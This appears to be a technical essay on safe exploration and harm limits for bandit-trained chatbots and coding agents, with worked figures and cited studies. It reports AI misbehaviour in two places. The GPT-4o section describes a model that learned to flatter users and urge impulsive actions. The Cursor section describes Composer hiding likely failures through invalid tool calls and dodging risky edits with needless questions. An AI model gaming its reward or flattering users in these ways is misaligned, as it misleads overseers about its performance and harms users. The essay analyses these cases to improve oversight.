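The table shows how misleading the remaining answers can be. The new policy uses long troubleshooting dialogues that tire the customers it doesn't help, so fewer of them stay to click "no".

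| Policy | Customers actually helped | Helped customers who answer | Other customers who answer | Recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| New policy | 40% | 30% | 5% | 80% |

The new policy helps 20% fewer customers than the baseline, which breaks a 10% limit, but its recorded success is higher. A conservative agent would count this as a gain and add it to the exploration budget.

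Under the baseline, 10,000 customers give 1,500 yeses and 500 noes, and 8,000 say nothing. The true success rate is 15% if none of the silent customers got help and 95% if all of them did. More traffic would not narrow this range if customers kept answering in the same proportions.

*Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) shows which assumptions would narrow the uncertainty about the baseline. The easiest case is data lost by accident, for example in a power cut. The agent can then ignore the missing rewards, but it learns more slowly. If it sees a fifth of the rewards, the regret bound rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

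In a harder case, some recorded fact about the conversation explains who doesn't answer the survey. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 customers clicked "None of the above" when the bot offered suggestions. Only 200 of them answer the survey, and 20% of those say yes. Of the other 6,000, 1,800 answer and 70% say yes. The raw success rate is 65%, because the second group supplies nine-tenths of the answers. Weighting each group by its number of customers gives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70%, or 50%. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that an agent that ignores such a fact can lose reward at a constant rate forever. In their simulation, a standard UCB agent lost reward at a roughly constant rate, even though it saw at least 80% of the rewards in every situation.

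Microsoft's team used a related correction. They trained a model on customers who had answered and used it to predict the answers of those who hadn't, based on facts such as whether the customer clicked "None of the above". They left out whether the customer had asked for a human, which would have predicted the answer well, because a bad experience probably causes the request. Training on the predicted rewards gave better results on held-out data than training on the recorded answers alone. But such a test can only check predictions for customers who answered, so it provides little evidence about whether those who didn't were different.

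The hardest case is the one in the table, where the outcome itself affects who answers. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that the agent can still recover the true average if it has another piece of information that is related to the outcome but doesn't affect whether customers with the same outcome answer. Suppose half of the baseline's 10,000 customers own an old product and half a new one:

- Owners of the old product give 1,050 yeses and 150 noes, and 3,800 are silent.
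- Owners of the new product give 450 yeses and 350 noes, and 4,200 are silent.

Let a be the number of silent helped customers for each yes, and b the number of silent unhelped customers for each no. Then 1,050a + 150b = 3,800 and 450a + 350b = 4,200, so a = 7/3 and b = 9. Adding the silent helped customers to the 1,500 who said yes gives 1,500 × (1 + 7/3) = 5,000 helped customers, which is the correct 50%.

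The calculation fails if the bot helps both groups equally often, because the two equations then contain the same information. It also gives a wrong answer if owners of new products are simply more willing to fill in surveys, and there is no way to tell this from the survey data. A company could check by contacting a random sample of the customers who didn't respond and trying hard to get a reply from each.

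The users who give feedback can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They note that as models improve, users may send fewer complaints about basic failures, so other conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback. A baseline's recorded average could then shift even if the baseline served every user as before.

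### The update that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. This was a rollout of a newly trained model to all users, not epsilon-greedy exploration, because OpenAI did not choose replies at random to learn from them. Before the rollout, OpenAI compared the new model with the existing one on live users, and the new model did better.

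OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the comparison as an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

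Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

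The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery, and OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began moving all users back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please raters. A conservative bandit with these ratings as its reward would have scored HH above the baseline and added to its budget with every flattering reply. Lowering α would not have helped, because the limit restricts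 only recorded losses.

The test may have been too short. Fortune quotes the view that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that people hate flattery when it is everywhere. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* likewise attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer test might well have shown that users were getting annoyed, but it would be less likely to catch harm to people who kept enjoying the flattery.

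Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs or to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings seem to have fallen mainly when users noticed the harm themselves. These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated other replies.

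A more carefully designed reward did not help much either. Anthropic had trained a preference model, which scores replies to guide training, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 32 generated replies to each of 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of harmful ones.

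OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems based on expert judgement or indirect measurements, even when the A/B results look good. This means high ratings can't override the experts' doubts, much as they couldn't override a separate harm signal.

### A new baseline every few hours

The code editor Cursor uses its users' live responses to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simple version of the reward, which is 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model should therefore show nothing when p is below 25%.

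The training method samples varied outputs from the model and reinforces those that get higher rewards, so it isn't epsilon-greedy either. It needs fresh data from the current model. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. For the same number of requests, this works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions and considerably fewer interruptions from rejected ones.

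A high acceptance rate alone would be a poor standard for comparison. Suppose that 10 of 100 requests have a 90% chance of acceptance and the other 90 have a 30% chance. A model that responds to all of them has an acceptance rate of 36% and receives 11 units of reward. A model that responds only to the 10 easy ones has a rate of 90% but receives 6.5. Cursor's reward avoids this problem, but the simple version still gives an accepted suggestion 0.75 even if the user later finds a bug in it.

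Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and deploys the new version only if there are no significant regressions.

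In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These measures are closer to what programmers want than a thumbs-up is, because people tend to remove code that doesn't work. But a new release every five hours leaves little time to measure how a version affects users before it becomes the next baseline. At that rate, the 30 small losses that add up to 26% could happen in about six days, unless the tests detected the decline.

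Composer also learned to increase its reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures weren't recorded. If it succeeds at 70 tasks out of 100 and makes an invalid call on 20 of the 30 it would fail, its recorded success rate rises from 70% to 87.5%, but users still have 30 unfinished tasks. This is the same missing-feedback problem, except that the agent's own behaviour determines which results are missing. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

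The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. If a bad edit scores -1 and a good one scores 1, an edit with a 40% chance of success scores -0.2 on average, while a question scores 0, even if it is unnecessary. The editing rate would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

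Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of this kind of gaming, but argue that it also makes gaming harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each attempt at cheating "becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

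The argument is strongest for programming, where users usually respond within an hour and can see whether the code runs. It also partly fits the GPT-4o update, since users exposed in a weekend what the A/B test had missed. But by then the model had reached everyone, and many people misled by a chatbot never complain. In most of the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found that users had acted on a false belief, the users still believed it.

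### A baseline that already does harm

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. A rule that a new model must be no more sycophantic than the current one could have stopped HH, but GG, as the current model, would have passed automatically.

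Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. These cases cannot all be attributed to GG, and some of the crises might have happened without a chatbot. Still, they are reason enough to ask whether the restored baseline was acceptable.

Even a limit on harm itself guarantees little if it is relative to such a baseline. In a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% as having a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They calculate that a chatbot with this rate and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. A limit that requires a new policy to be "no worse than before" would also allow 76,000 a day, and a tolerance of 10% would raise that to 83,600.

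An average over all traffic can also hide differences in risk between topics. In the study, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the harms it examined, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A company could therefore improve its overall average by serving programmers better, even if people who ask about their relationships fare no better, or worse.

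A conservative limit can even keep a harmful baseline in use when a safer replacement is available. Suppose the baseline gets a yes from 70% of users, partly because it flatters them, and a more honest policy gets 62%. With a 10% limit the floor is 63%, so each use of the honest policy falls 0.01 short, and the agent has to keep returning to the flattering baseline to make up the difference. OpenAI faced a similar conflict with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Outside experts found it safer, but some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5%.

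Defenders of conservative methods can fairly reply that the limit is meant to control only additional losses, and that a company should repair a harmful baseline before it lets an agent learn. To do that, the company must first discover the harm, and in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Caution also prolongs the harm to people the baseline is already hurting. If the baseline sends the dangerous battery advice 5,000 times a day, each day of delay in replacing it exposes another 5,000 users to that advice.

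The designers could instead set an absolute limit, such as one dangerous reply per million decisions. At ten million decisions a day, that limit allows ten dangerous replies, so a baseline that sends 5,000 a day exceeds it by a factor of 500. A conservative bandit's guarantee depends on having a safe action to fall back on when its budget runs out, and this baseline doesn't provide one.

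## Limiting harm separately from reward: constrained and risk-averse bandits

An agent can keep to an absolute limit on harm only if it records harm separately from reward. Clicks don't show whether advice was dangerous, and if the designers subtract a penalty from the reward for each harm, a large enough gain in clicks can still offset the penalty.

In a constrained bandit, the agent observes a reward and a harm score after each action. The harm score might be 1 if the reply harmed the user and 0 if it didn't, so that its mean is the probability of harm. The agent looks for the highest reward among actions that keep the harm score within a limit, which excludes a reply that exceeds the limit even if users like it.

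### A limit on the total and a limit on each decision

Suppose the limit is one harm per 1,000 decisions. One message in a hundred is about batteries, and the agent's usual reply to these harms 5% of users. Its replies to all other messages harm 0.01%. At ten million decisions a day, the agent harms 5,000 people who asked about batteries and 990 others. The total of 5,990 is within a cumulative limit, which allows 10,000. A per-decision limit rules out the battery reply, because its risk is 50 times the limit. Separate limits for each domain, like those Kachuee and Lee set on changes in behaviour, would detect the problem only if battery questions had their own domain.

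Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe how a cumulative limit lets an agent "bank" safety in some rounds and spend it in others. To prevent this, they add up only the excess:

max(0, cost₁ − limit) + max(0, cost₂ − limit) + …

Each battery question adds 0.049 to this sum, or 4,900 a day, and no number of safe replies elsewhere reduces it.

A per-decision limit can still allow averaging if it applies to the policy rather than the action. In the bandit example in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent chooses a policy in each round and draws an action from it, and the limit applies to the policy's expected outcome. If an epsilon-greedy agent has a 0.0005 probability of sending a reply that is certain to harm the user, the expected harm from that reply is 0.0005. The agent can therefore meet a limit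 of 0.001 at every decision and still harm 5,000 people a day. To protect those people, the limit has to apply to the action drawn.

### Enlarging a set of safe actions

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) presents Safe-LUCB, a method that applies a limit to each action while the agent is still learning which actions meet it.

In a simplified example with only one feature, the shop's agent decides how many days, from 0 to 30, to ask a customer to wait for a late parcel before offering a replacement. Long waits save the shop money because many parcels turn up. But each day adds a fixed, unknown amount to the risk of serious harm, such as the customer running out of something essential. The designers know this amount is at most 2 percentage points, and they set the limit on the risk at 10%.

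1. The agent starts by assuming the worst. Even at 2 points a day, a wait of five days meets the limit, so it draws waits at random from 0 to 5 days.
2. It estimates the daily risk from the results. If the true figure is 0.5 points, about 2,200 customers give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7.
3. It permits every wait that meets the limit at the top of this interval. Since 10/0.7 is about 14, it can now ask for up to 14 days.
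4. It chooses the most promising permitted wait, using an optimistic estimate of the reward, and updates its estimates with the result. As the interval narrows, the longest permitted wait approaches the true limit of 20 days.

In the full method, each action is a feature vector x, and an unknown weight vector μ determines both the recorded loss and the harm. The safety constraint is μᵀBx ≤ c, and the designers know the matrix B, the limit c and an upper bound S on the norm of μ. The starting set contains every action with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S, because such an action meets the constraint for any μ within that bound. After the random phase, the agent permits an action only if it meets the constraint for every μ in the confidence set.

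How much this caution adds to regret depends on the safety gap, the distance between the limit and the harm of the best safe action. If the designers know that the gap is positive, the random phase can be short, and regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of decisions, as it does without a safety limit. Halving the gap makes the random phase about four times as long. If the gap is zero or unknown, the proven bound grows like the number of decisions to the power 2/3. For ten million decisions, that is about 15 times larger than the square root, ignoring constants and logarithms. Amani and colleagues also give a version that estimates the gap as it runs, which did better in simulation but has no separate proof.

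### Applying these assumptions to free text

Safe-LUCB needs a starting set of actions known to be safe because, when the constraints are unknown, even the first action might be unsafe (*Safety in the Face of Adversity*, 2025). Gangrade and Saligrama likewise note that an agent can avoid all violations only if it has a known safe action. Without one, it can at best make the total excess grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

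Offering no wait at all is the obvious safe choice for a late parcel. A chatbot could refuse to answer or hand the user over to a human, but a refusal isn't harmless to someone who goes on charging a swelling battery. The safe action must also have some margin. Gangrade and Saligrama's regret bound contains the factor

1 + (reward lost by the safe action)/(its margin below the limit)

Suppose handovers harm 8 people in 10,000, the limit is 10 in 10,000, and a handover gives 0.1 less reward than the best safe action. The margin is 2 in 10,000, so the factor is 1 + 0.1/0.0002, or 501. Limits on rare harms leave very small margins, so the bound may be too loose to be useful even when a safe action exists.

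The harm must also change predictably with the action's features. After step 3, the shop's agent can ask customers to wait 14 days, although it has never asked anyone to wait more than five. This is sound if each day adds the same risk. If many customers run out of medicine after a week, the agent will exceed the limit even though it calculates that the wait is safe.

For free text, the features would probably be an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a sentence. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats safe text generation as a constrained decision problem and draws on work that learns constraints as linear functions of features, separately from reward. A good embedding may well separate "stop charging it" from "don't stop charging it", but Safe-LUCB's guarantee requires the linear rule to hold for every reply the agent might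 permit, including kinds nobody has tested.

Vetted replies avoid the need to describe all possible text, but if each reply has a separate risk, results from the safe replies provide no information about the others. The safe set then never grows unless someone tests the other replies outside the live system. Gangrade and Saligrama's method for hard limits moves a risky action part of the way towards a safe one. This can shorten a wait from 14 days to nine, but there is usually no reply halfway between two pieces of advice.

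Amani and colleagues' agent also never observes harm directly, but calculates it from the recorded loss using the known matrix B. To do the same, a chatbot's designers would need to know exactly how ratings translate into harm, and the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users showed how badly ratings can reflect harm. Gangrade and Saligrama's agent observes a noisy measurement of harm after each action, which is more realistic if the company has such a measurement.

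### Thompson sampling with a second metric

In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) worked on video uploads at Facebook, where higher-quality uploads take longer and fail more often. The agent had to raise quality while keeping each upload's chance of success at no less than (1 − α) times its chance under the existing policy. They applied the limit to each decision for fairness, because a cumulative limit could hide worse service for some networks or devices.

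At each decision, the agent draws one plausible model of both metrics from its current beliefs. It removes the actions that break the limit under that model, then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward.

Daulton and colleagues compared their method with two versions of Kazerouni and colleagues' conservative method in 1,000 simulated problems, each with 100 actions. The version with a cumulative limit learned policies that broke the per-decision limit more than 40% of the time at larger values of α. The version with a strict per-decision limit never broke it but hardly moved away from the baseline. Daulton and colleagues' method earned much more reward than the strict version and eventually met the limit with high probability, with occasional violations.

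In the live system, which handled millions of uploads a day, every policy produced by ordinary Thompson sampling made uploads less reliable. With the safety limit, many settings improved both quality and reliability. The team found those settings through A/B tests, during which some users received worse service.

The method has no proof of safety, and it occasionally violates the limit because it draws harm rates at random. Suppose a reply harms 10% of users, the limit is 1%, and the reply has caused no harm in two tries. Starting from a uniform prior, the agent draws a harm rate below 1% about 3% of the time, and the reply then passes the check. After 20 harmless tries, which have a 12% chance of happening, it passes about 19% of the time. Such violations may be acceptable when the harm is a failed upload, which the user can repeat.

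### When the average cost is within the limit

All the limits so far apply to expected cost. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) instead limits the cost that actually occurs, requiring it to stay at or below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ at each decision. It studies problems where the agent chooses a dose between 0 and 1 and larger doses have less predictable effects.

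Suppose a full dose has a mean cost of 0.3, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. A limit on expected cost permits the full dose, although its cost will exceed 0.5 about 16% of the time if the noise is normal. Dragazis and Pacchiano's condition, with dose effects proportional to the dose, is

dose × [0.3 + 0.2 × √(2 ln(1/δ))] ≤ 0.5

With δ at 0.001, the largest permitted dose is 0.48, and the cost exceeds the threshold about once in 10,000 decisions.

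In their experiments, the method broke the threshold in 0.02% of decisions, against 13% to 24% for a method that limits expected cost. With ten million decisions a day, 0.02% would still be 2,000 violations a day. They also tested the method on NASA battery data, with temperature as the cost and language-model embeddings of recent measurements as the context. Because they fitted a linear model to part of the data and treated it as the truth, this test could not show whether harm is linear in the embeddings.

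One version of epsilon-greedy takes a known safe dose, instead of a uniformly random one, with probability ε. Its regret was comparable at ε = 0.5, with less computation. This works because every non-zero dose provides information about all the others. A chatbot that kept sending one safe reply would learn only about that reply, unless its replies shared features.

### Two policies with the same average

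Risk-averse bandits keep a single reward but judge an action by more than its mean. One common criterion is mean-variance, under which the agent looks for the lowest value of

variance − ρ × mean

where ρ sets how much extra variance is acceptable in return for a higher mean. Another is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At the 1% level, it is the average outcome among the worst 1% of cases.

Suppose a helpful reply scores 1, a useless one 0 and a seriously harmful one −99. Consider two policies, one that sometimes gives useless replies and one that occasionally gives seriously harmful ones.

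| | Sometimes useless | Occasionally disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 1 for 90% of users, 0 for 10% | 1 for 99.9% of users, −99 for 0.1% |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 9.99 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0 | −9 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 0 | −99 |

At the 10% level, CVaR doesn't distinguish the policies, so designers have to choose a level about as small as the share of users they worry about. Variance does distinguish them, but it penalizes unusually good outcomes as much as bad ones.

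*Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) gives an algorithm that chooses the action whose mean-variance could plausibly be the lowest. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016) describes the regret bounds known for such methods at the time, which were weaker than those for ordinary bandits. Over T decisions, they grew like √T rather than log T on a fixed problem, and like T^(2/3) rather than √T in the worst case.

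The guarantees for CVaR are stronger. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, give the first methods proved asymptotically optimal for CVaR when rewards lie within known bounds, meaning that in the long run regret grows at the lowest rate theory allows. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) proves logarithmic regret bounds for normally distributed rewards, and *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (2026) extends optimality to a broader class. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) finds intrinsic limits on how reliably CVaR can be learned when extreme outcomes are common enough to give the distribution a heavy tail.

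These results describe how quickly an agent comes to favour the action with the better tail, but the agent still has to try the actions on users to find out which one that is. After 1,000 uses, the occasionally disastrous policy has a 37% chance of having caused no disaster. If it has caused none, its observed rewards have a mean of 1, a variance of 0 and a CVaR of 1 at every level, so it looks better than the other policy on all three measures. With yes/no clicks, CVaR doesn't help even in the long run. All 20 replies in the running example, including the dangerous one, get a no from more than 1% of users, so they all have a CVaR of 0 at the 1% level.

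Designers can also use a chance constraint, which limits how often an outcome is worse than some threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use one when fine-tuning language models. They first prove that a limit on the average can allow frequent severe failures. For example, if the average safety loss must stay below 0.1 and a loss above 1 is unacceptable, a model that loses 1.1 on 9% of prompts and nothing on the rest still passes.

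One training method aims to let no more than 5% of safety examples get worse by more than a set amount. At each step, it changes the ordinary update only as much as this limit requires. In tests where half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, it consistently outperformed existing defences. The method trains on stored examples, so it doesn't expose users to harm during training, but like a conservative limit, it can preserve the old model's faults.

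### Epsilon-greedy's accidental caution

*Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) shows that epsilon-greedy becomes risk-averse without being designed to. Suppose one reply always gets three stars and another gets one or five with equal probability, so both average three. If the varied reply starts badly, the agent rarely sends it and is slow to correct the low estimate. A good start leads the agent to send it often, which soon corrects the high estimate. The agent therefore underestimates the varied reply most of the time and favours the predictable one. The shop's agent underestimated the handover in the same way.

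The probability of choosing the predictable action provably approaches one if ε shrinks to zero slowly enough, that action always gives the same reward, no other action has a higher mean reward, and the other actions' rewards vary symmetrically around their means. The preference for the predictable action was weaker in simulations without the fixed reward or the symmetry. Giving extra weight to results from actions the agent was unlikely to choose can remove the preference, as can adding an optimism bonus for actions it has tried only a few times.

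This might steer the greedy choice away from some harmful actions, if the reward records the harm and varies because of it. But the random draws remain uniform, so the dangerous reply in the running example still reaches 5,000 users a day.

Low variance is also a poor sign of safety. The dangerous reply that 10% of users like has a variance of 0.09, while the greedy reply, which 70% like, has a variance of 0.21. With yes/no rewards, two equally popular replies always have the same variance, so the agent cannot reduce variance by choosing one over the other.

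### Three hundred thousand harmless trials

A separate harm signal still leaves the agent with the problem of detecting rare harm. If an action harms someone with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5% at p = 0.00001, which gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.00001), or about 300,000

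An epsilon-greedy agent that draws the action with probability 0.0005 needs 600 million decisions to collect these 300,000 trials. The large service makes that many decisions in 60 days, while a service with 10,000 decisions a day takes 164 years. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the trials harm three people on average. If only one harmed user in ten reports it, the agent needs three million trials without a report, which takes the large service 600 days.

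Trials accumulate much faster for an action that is already the greedy one. The agent sends the greedy reply about 9.9 million times a day, so it collects 300,000 trials in about 45 minutes. But a greedy reply with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 harms about 99 people a day, compared with one person every 20 days if the agent sent it only in random draws. Designers can therefore promote a reply in stages to gather useful evidence before it harms many people. At 1% of decisions, the same reply would get 300,000 trials in three days and harm about three people before they decided whether to go further.

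All of this assumes the trials are alike. A reply that is safe for most people may be dangerous for people with a particular medical condition, and 300,000 trials on the general public may include only a few people who have it. A language model that writes a new reply each time may never repeat an action exactly, so someone has to decide which replies count as the same action.

### Stopping a test early

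*A/B Tests Under a Safety Budget* (Si, Blanchet and colleagues, 2022) studies tests that end as soon as their total reward falls a set amount below what the existing version would have earned. The experimenter then picks the version with the highest average so far. If the versions' rewards have equal variances, the best split gives the leading version at least as large a share of users as it would get without the budget. This helps because better versions use up the budget more slowly, so the test runs longer. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards and a known mean for the existing version.

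C is a limit on reward, so gains can offset losses. A company could instead stop a test after a fixed number of harms. If each dangerous reply led to an immediate report, a limit of ten harms would stop the running example after about 20,000 decisions, or three minutes. If reports took a day to arrive, about 5,000 people would get the dangerous reply before the test stopped. An action that harms one person in 100,000 would take a million trials on average to cause ten harms, so the test would probably end for other reasons.

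### Screening replies before users see them

A classifier can check each candidate reply before the agent sends it. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) consider absolute safety guarantees for dialogue impractical or impossible, and suggest conditional ones instead. Given a model that predicts unsafe replies, designers could put an upper bound on how often the agent produces a reply that the model classifies as unsafe.

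This works well for rare harms because most of the testing can happen without users. Suppose staff review 3,000 randomly chosen candidate replies and find none that are dangerous. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1 candidate in 1,000 is dangerous. If the classifier also catches all of 300 known dangerous replies, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If both bounds hold, a dangerous reply gets through less than once in 100,000 decisions. Staff reach this bound by reading 3,300 texts instead of running 300,000 trials on the public.

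The second bound applies only if the 300 test replies resemble the dangerous ones the agent would produce. Obvious examples written by staff may be much easier to catch than dangerous advice that sounds confident and plausible. Classifiers can also make mistakes that look strange to people. Henderson and colleagues had to correct a hate-speech classifier that flagged "killing" a process, a normal expression in the computer-support forum they were studying.

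The effect of a classifier's error rate depends on whether the agent generates its replies or picks them from a fixed list. If the agent generates new text each time, a classifier that misses 5% of dangerous replies lets through about 250 of the 5,000 a day. With a fixed list, a classifier that sees only the reply's text gives the same result every time, so it either stops all 5,000 or lets them all through until someone notices.

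Optimisation can invalidate the calculation based on staff review. Suppose the agent writes 100 candidates for each message, discards those that the classifier rejects, and sends the one it expects users to like most. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 1% of these, about one batch in 1,000 contains a dangerous candidate that passed. In the worst case, that candidate always ranks highest and the agent sends 10,000 dangerous messages a day, compared with 100 if it had written and screened only one candidate per message. Training the agent against the classifier could have a similar effect, much as Composer learned to make invalid tool calls when those failures went unrecorded.

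A stricter threshold catches more dangerous replies but blocks more safe ones. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of safe replies, about 100,000 users a day get a fallback message. They are likely to include many of the people asking about batteries, medicines or other subjects where dangerous replies occur, and some of these people need a correct answer quickly.

The classifier also can't use information that the user hasn't given. "Yes, you can charge it overnight" is harmless advice for most phones, but neither the agent nor the classifier can detect a swelling battery that the customer hasn't mentioned.

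## Actions that cannot be undone

Screening still lets some harmful actions through, and how much they matter depends on whether anyone can undo them. The shop's agent can replace a broken tracking link a minute after sending it, but it cannot take back a customer's new address after giving it to a violent former partner.

### Correcting a message and undoing its effect

*POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning, an older branch of AI, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the state that existed before it. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on what the state includes. An agent can easily restore the text of a conversation by deleting a message or sending a correction, but this may not undo any of the effects on the user's money, health, privacy or beliefs. For the user, an action is irreversible if nobody can return them to the situation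 they were in before it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exactly restoring an earlier state after an agent uses software tools. A full record of that state must exist, the agent must have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. If exact restoration is impossible, compensation may achieve an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the example of cancelling a booked ticket for a fee.

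| The agent's action | Undoing the output | Undoing the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the wrong tracking link | Send the right one | Yes, apart from a minute of the customer's time |
| Orders an unwanted replacement | Cancel the order | Yes before dispatch, and afterwards at the cost of a return |
| Reveals another customer's address | Delete the message | No, once someone has read it |
| Tells a patient to stop a medicine | Send a correction | Only if the patient reads it in time |
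| Persuades a user of something false | Send a correction | Often in part, sometimes fully |
| Annoys a customer, who leaves | Send an apology | Only if the customer comes back |

False beliefs are the hardest case to classify as reversible or irreversible. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for it. Their belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a second conversation, the chatbot rebutted its own false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level.

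Corrections have worked less well in other research. In a typical experiment, people read that carelessly stored chemicals caused a fire and later read a retraction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that afterwards, these people often still rely on the false cause more than people who never read about it. The chatbot's correction may have worked better because it came immediately and addressed each claim. A deployed agent would have to find out that it had misled someone and then reach them before it could correct the error.

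Beliefs can also fade without a correction. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a chatbot's persuasive effect remained after a month. But someone who sells a house because of a false belief doesn't get the house back when the belief fades.

Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the original file erased the second person's work every time. Merging the changes preserved it, but when both edits were on the same line, the merging method left the file unchanged for a human to resolve. Similarly, if the shop restored a customer's account to its state from that morning, it would delete the delivery address they added at noon.

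### Why a bandit never pays for lasting damage

In a contextual bandit, the agent's action with one customer does not affect the next, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single mistake loses at most 1 unit of reward.

Suppose a customer contacts the shop once a week and clicks yes 70% of the time, until an exploratory reply drives them away. The agent records one no. Over the next year, the shop loses about 36 yeses from this customer, but those losses don't lower the agent's average, because customers who have left add no new data.

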